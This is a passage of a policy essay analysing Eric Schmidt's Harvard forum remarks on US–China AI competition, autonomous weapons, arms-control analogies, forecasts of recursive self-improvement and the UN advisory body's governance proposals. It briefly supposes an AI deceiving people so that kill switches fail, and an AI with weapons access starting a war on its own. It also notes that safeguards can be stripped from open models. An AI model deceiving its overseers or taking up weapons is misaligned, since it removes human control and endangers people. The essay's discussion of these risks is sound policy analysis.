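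American values would also do little to stop them. The committees found that users can strip the safeguards from an open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and someone who wants to avoid that expense can pick a model with weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks in an evaluation described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The values built into a model matter for ordinary users, who mostly don't modify it. Schmidt's 2025 proposal is therefore a reasonable answer to Chinese influence, but it doesn't solve the problem he raised in 2023.

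### Cheap weapons and fast wars

Schmidt expected the competition to change what makes a country powerful. In 2023 he said "innovation power" would replace soft power, the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for influence without military force. He thought national security would depend on how quickly a country could innovate in response to what its opponent had just built.

For this reason, he advised buying many cheap satellites instead of a few elaborate ones. An enemy can destroy a handful of expensive systems, but it is "very hard" to shoot down all of a large number "over and over again". He saw the future of national security in general the same way, as "a very large number of distributed systems".

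In 2024 he said, "You can see the future of war if you go to Ukraine." Russia Matters reported that both speakers cited Ukraine's use of drones to make up for its lack of a traditional air force and navy. Naval drones such as the Sea Baby had disrupted Russian operations in the Black Sea and helped Ukraine ship its grain.

This is good evidence that cheap systems can hold off an expensive fleet. It gives weaker support to another of Schmidt's 2023 claims, that in an AI-enabled war "you're better off focusing on offense than defense". Ukraine was defending itself, and it used the drones largely to keep a stronger navy away from its trade. The case for satellites is also about surviving an attack. Schmidt may have meant that armies should rely on numbers instead of trying to protect each system, but that is still a way of defending.

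Schmidt also said in 2023 that AI-enabled war is too fast for a human in the loop. The Gazette noted that American military law required human control and oversight. Yet in 2024 he said the "most obvious restriction" for America and China to agree on was one on automatic weapons systems. He worried that an AI with direct access to weapons could start a war on its own.

These statements are compatible if the first is a prediction and the second is a way to avoid that outcome. If machines react faster than people, each side has a reason to take people out of the decision, but each is worse off when both do, so an agreement could help them both. However, the faster the machines are, the more a country gains by breaking the agreement, and an outsider who watches a drone strike cannot tell whether a person approved it.

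It would help to separate the decision to start a war from decisions made during one. A government could let a machine shoot down incoming missiles, where seconds matter, and still require a person to order an attack on another country. Schmidt's remark about speed applies best to cases like missile defense, but his example of an AI starting a war is about the decision to attack. The reports of the two talks do not show him making this distinction. An agreement covering all automatic weapons would be much harder to reach than one on starting a war.

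### Does nuclear arms control offer a model?

Allison saw a precedent for such agreements in arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kissinger and Allison (2023) made this case in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs on 13 October 2023, two days after Allison's first conversation with Schmidt. The two countries were deadly rivals, they wrote, but still found shared interests. The two countries banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, limited missile defences so that neither side would feel pressed to strike first, and worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

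Kissinger and Allison thought America and China could do something similar because only those two countries could train the most sophisticated models, which gave them a "narrow window of opportunity". They proposed a private meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November and a joint advisory group that would include scientists from both countries. They dismissed calls to pause AI development, abolish it or create a global body to control it, arguing that similar nuclear proposals had failed and that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

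In *The Path to AI Arms Control* they described three differences between the two cases: private companies lead in AI, whereas governments led in nuclear weapons; AI is digital, so inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles; and AI is moving too fast for negotiations that take decades. In *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) still called nuclear weapons the most recent analogous case.

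The second difference weakens their argument the most. By their own account, nuclear constraints emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing. If nobody can verify an AI agreement, the history they cite suggests that any agreement will be limited. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also examined what makes military AI hard to control, but thought governments could take steps now to improve the odds of later agreements.

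The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* also raised a political difficulty when it asked how Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while US chip controls specifically targeted China. Open models have since made the difficulty worse. The Soviet Union wanted few countries to have the bomb, but the House committees found that China deliberately distributes open models to make other countries depend on them. That gives China little reason to join a pact against the spread of AI, at least until the models endanger China itself.

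The precedent of nuclear arms control has also weakened. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limits long-range weapons, in 2023.

Even so, America and China reached one small agreement the weekend before Schmidt's 2024 conversation, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. National security adviser Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point.

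The Lima statement required no change in US policy, which already kept a human in the loop for nuclear decisions (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). It was also easier to make than the agreement Schmidt wanted. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike has time to let a person decide whether to retaliate, but a drone crew under attack may have only seconds. The statement put no limit on drones and called only for a "prudent and responsible" approach to military AI.

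## How fast AI would advance and who should limit it

The sooner AI becomes much more capable, the more urgently governments need agreements on it. At the Forum in 2023 and 2025, Schmidt gave several dates for when this would happen, and some have now passed.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with "actual facts and also recency" | October 2023 | October 2026 | Partly met |
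| An AI assistant for everyone | October 2023 | October 2026 to October 2028 | Open |
| Doubled productivity | October 2023 | October 2026 to October 2028 | Open, but far off in national figures |
| An AI doctor | October 2023 | October 2028 | Open |
| AI mathematicians (a belief Schmidt reported) | December 2025 | December 2026 | Met |
| Recursive self-improvement, according to "the San Francisco people" | December 2025 | December 2027 | Open |
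| Recursive self-improvement, according to Schmidt | December 2025 | December 2029 | Open |

### Assistants, productivity and medicine

The first forecast, by Schmidt, was modest. He said models took so long to train that they were "always out of date", and he expected developers to fix this and to ground the models' answers in facts. Chatbots can now search the web, which solves much of the first problem, but they still get facts wrong, as the tests before the 2026 midterms showed.

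Martinez reported that Schmidt also expected productivity to double with the help of AI assistants. If he meant the whole economy, this is very unlikely to happen within five years, because it would require growth of about 15% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year. At that rate, it would take about 33 years to double.

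He may have meant only that a person with an assistant can do a task in half the time. That could be true of many tasks without much effect on the national figure. If AI halves the time for a fifth of someone's work, that person's output rises by only about 11%, because the other four-fifths take as long as before.

Schmidt presented the AI doctor more as a hope than as a prediction. "We can hope that in the next five years", he said, such a system would bring "all of the medical care in the world up to some base level". That would require much more than an AI that diagnoses well, because a correct diagnosis does little for a patient whose clinic has no drugs.

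Schmidt gave no date for his claim that AI would not cause widespread job loss. He argued that there is "a shortage of humans being born", so automation is the only way to grow the economy. But birth rates change the size of the workforce over decades, and Schmidt expected AI to double productivity within five years. If AI did replace workers that quickly, low birth rates would not help the people who lost their jobs. Employment figures from a period of 2% productivity growth are weak evidence of whether he was right, because the change he predicted has not happened yet.

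### The "San Francisco consensus"

By 2025 Schmidt was using the name "San Francisco consensus" for the view that AI would transform every aspect of human life within a few years. At the Forum that December he explained the reasoning behind it. Developers add data, electricity and chips, and "you get this emergent behavior, one after the other". Models first learned language, then became agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and are now learning to reason. When these abilities come together, the result is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself or builds its successors with little or no human direction.

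Schmidt called the first step "the scaling law", but researchers usually use that term for the narrower finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its size, data and computing power grow. This finding doesn't show which new abilities will appear, or when, and it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do AI research. The last step of the argument is therefore a guess based on the success of the earlier ones.

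A shortage of inputs could also slow scaling. In a later interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Schmidt discussed a 92-gigawatt energy crisis facing American data centres.

The four-year forecast in The Harvard Crimson's headline was not really an independent estimate, because Schmidt reached it by doubling other people's. The Sociable's *‘I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit’* (2025), a hostile article that quotes the recording at length, reports him saying, "If you ask the San Francisco people, they'll say two years", and then, "If you ask me, I double that to four years".

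Schmidt seems to have used the same doubling rule earlier that year. *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki, 2025) gave the consensus timeline as three years and Schmidt's own as six. So Schmidt's forecast shortened because the insiders' did. Doubling is a sensible way to correct for optimism, but it doesn't help if the insiders are wrong about the whole idea.

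### AI mathematicians and self-improvement

Schmidt told the Forum on 1 December 2025 that "many people believe that there will be AI mathematicians in the next year". That prediction proved right in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

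The Unique Games Conjecture is a clearer example. An OpenAI model proved it in October. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, called the construction in the proof completely new. Although mathematicians also decide which problems are worth solving, few human mathematicians ever prove anything as important.

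Progress towards self-improvement is less clear. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. However, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

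These statements can both be true. Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps build its successors, a weaker condition than Schmidt's "learning on its own". By Schmidt's definition, a lab where people still guide most of the code changes has not reached self-improvement. AI's help could also account for much of the recent progress without speeding up progress overall, if the older ways of improving models are producing less than they used to.

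Mathematics may be easier for AI than AI research is. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, so a model can get quick feedback on whether an idea worked. A lab may have to train a new model to test an idea for improving one, which takes time and many chips. If this is the main obstacle, the proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence for Schmidt's 2029 date than they seem.

### Where would Schmidt stop?

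In 2023 Schmidt mostly warned about misuse, such as "significant damage from a cyber attack" or from "biological tech". The Harvard Gazette described his "extreme risks" as AI being used to cause massive loss of life. He also raised the problem of alignment. An AI with the wrong goals could do harm that nobody intended, and laws against misuse would not prevent it.

He wanted governments to lead on regulation, though he thought it would be "tough" to anticipate every misuse or to expect every country to be as committed as the West. A year later, according to Russia Matters, he warned, "This technology, right now, benefits the dictator over the rule of the many." Laws that restrain companies might also give a government more control over AI, so it matters a lot whether anything restrains the government.

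In 2024, Schmidt also said that "we should stop" once people no longer know what AI systems are doing. Taken literally, this would have required stopping already, because the UN's advisers on AI had written two months earlier that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs. Schmidt presumably meant something narrower, such as AI systems changing themselves in ways that people can no longer follow, but anyone applying the rule would need to know which kind of ignorance counts.

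Russia Matters linked the remark to "kill switches" for rogue AI. A switch only helps if someone notices the problem in time, which could be harder if AI learned to deceive people, a possibility raised in the same summary. A developer also cannot switch off an open model after others have downloaded it.

In March 2025 Schmidt, Scale AI head Alexandr Wang and Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks warned about superintelligence. Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* that they thought treating the AI race like the wartime project to build the atomic bomb could backfire.

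By December he was less specific about where to stop. He told the Forum that somebody would have to say "We just went too far", but added, "It is not agreed to where that point is." He did say that it would be "not a good idea" for an AI to decide to get access to weapons. He didn't say who would have to speak up. A company that stops on its own falls behind its competitors, and a government that stops its companies may fall behind another country.

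A country can adopt some limits, such as restricting chatbots for children, without waiting for China to do the same, since it gives up little in the race. At the same session, Schmidt called the spread of AI among children "a mass experiment on human development" and said there was no data on what it does to them.

### Why the UN's advisers did not propose an agency

Carme Artigas and James Manyika had been working on the international side of this question for a year when they came to the Forum. They spoke on a Wednesday evening, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The date was most likely Wednesday, 23 October 2024, because Manyika was at Harvard that day, according to the Belfer Center's notice for *Belfer Seminar with James Manyika, Senior Vice President at Google*. Meghan O'Sullivan questioned them about *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of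 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The report and their remarks elsewhere that autumn give the fullest account of their position.

The UN had convened 39 experts from 33 countries to write it. They made seven recommendations.

| Proposal | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Publish an independent yearly assessment of AI's capabilities and risks, with extra reports on new dangers |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year to compare rules and share information about serious incidents |
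| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards, and find the gaps |
| Capacity development network | Give researchers and officials training, computing power and data |
| Global fund | Help countries that can't afford these things |
| Data framework | Set common principles for the data used to train AI |
| AI office | Support the other six with a small staff under the Secretary-General |

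None of these would stop a company or a country from building anything. Several are about sharing AI's benefits, a large part of the co-chairs' case. Artigas and Manyika wrote in a newspaper article that seizing AI's opportunities was "just as important" as guarding against its harms. Semafor's *Global South risks becoming victim to ‘AI divide’* (2024) reported Manyika's warning that the existing digital divide could become an AI divide. The report's figures support this concern. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, and 118 countries had no part in any of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN.

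The advisers had also considered an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They decided that nobody had yet made the case for one, and that governments had little interest in "an expensive new organization". They wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year.

Artigas gave another reason at a Fortune conference that November. Burleigh (2024) quoted her in *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international* as saying that the Geneva Convention already covers AI in defence and that the World Intellectual Property Organization covers intellectual property. A new agency would also mean a huge reorganisation.

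This works well for copyright but less well for the dangers Schmidt described, because the laws of war govern how armies use a weapon and barely cover a company training a model that it might lose control of. Even according to the report, no UN body deals with AI comprehensively. The argument about appetite is stronger, since an agency could not inspect major powers that refused to join it. That argument is also convenient for Manyika's employer, Google, which such an agency would have had to monitor.

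### Would competing states accept limits?

The advisers suggested that governments might start work on an agency later if they faced the prospect of uncontrollable AI, if someone deployed systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if there were signs of superintelligence. The advisers attached no measurements to these conditions, so governments could disagree about whether a system met them. The proposed AI office was supposed to make common risk thresholds an early priority.

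If the United States and China both came to believe that a self-improving AI might escape human control, each would prefer that neither built one. But each would also worry that the other was building one in secret, and the worry would be reasonable if Schmidt was right that a lead of a few months can grow into a huge one. The reward for cheating is therefore highest when the danger is greatest. An agreement would be easier to make earlier, when less is at stake, but governments see less reason to make one then. The advisers recognised part of this problem, writing that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, "any response will come too late".

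Limits on AI depend a lot on whether each side can check on the other. The advisers thought nuclear weapons were a limited comparison because they are expensive to build and hard to hide, while "weaponization of AI promises to be neither". This is true of misusing a finished model on rented computers, but less true of training the most powerful new models, which takes large data centres that are difficult to conceal. So a limit on training might be easier to verify than a limit on use, although inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

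The report also gives civil aviation as a precedent for enforcing standards without a world police force. Countries enforce international aviation safety standards by restricting access to their markets. Governments could likewise refuse to let a company sell AI services unless it met common standards. This would give companies a strong reason to comply, but it would not cover a lab that kept its most dangerous model for its own use.

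### Is the UN the right place?

The best reason to doubt that the UN could limit AI is that it gives nearly every country a voice but cannot force the most powerful ones to act. World Politics Review pointed out that carbon emissions keep rising after decades of UN climate meetings. Kissinger and Allison argued in 2023 that the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, should start by talking to each other. On this view, bringing in more than 190 governments slows down the US-China negotiation, which is the only one that could work.

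Bremmer and Schaake (2024), rapporteurs for the advisory body, admitted that the international community often fails in this way. They still saw hope in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that UN members adopted that September. In *The U.N. Is Still the Best Forum to Tackle AI Governance*, LaForge (2024) also defended a leading role for the UN despite its weaknesses, because he saw rising AI nationalism as a threat to cooperation. GZERO Media (2024) reported Artigas's argument that no single nation can manage AI's harms.

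Two rival powers can negotiate secret inspections or a limit on training faster than the UN General Assembly can. But they can't speak for the countries that will have to live with AI built elsewhere. As strong open models spread, more of those countries will be able to misuse AI or will need help to stop others from misusing it. The UN is better placed to give all of them the same scientific evidence, which could also help the two rivals agree on what they fear.

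### What followed

The General Assembly acted on the first two items on the advisers' list within a year. On 26 August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, which created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* noted that the resolution was not binding and that sceptics and supporters of centralised governance clearly disagreed. Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025) described meetings that September at which officials and industry figures told the Security Council and the General Assembly that AI needed more international scrutiny.

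The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and Columbia IGP's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) summarised the central warning, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The advisers had said that governments might need a stronger institution in a similar situation, but the panel has no power to create one.

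Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Thousands of people took part, according to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening session. Ressa had no doubt that the UN was the right body to act. "Now the question is, will its Member States move?" she said in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

The United States, the most important member state, gave a discouraging answer that autumn. In early November Donald Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His first remark leaves room for a narrow agreement that binds China equally, but his second makes an agency with inspection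 powers very unlikely for now, since it would need American consent to enter most of the leading labs.
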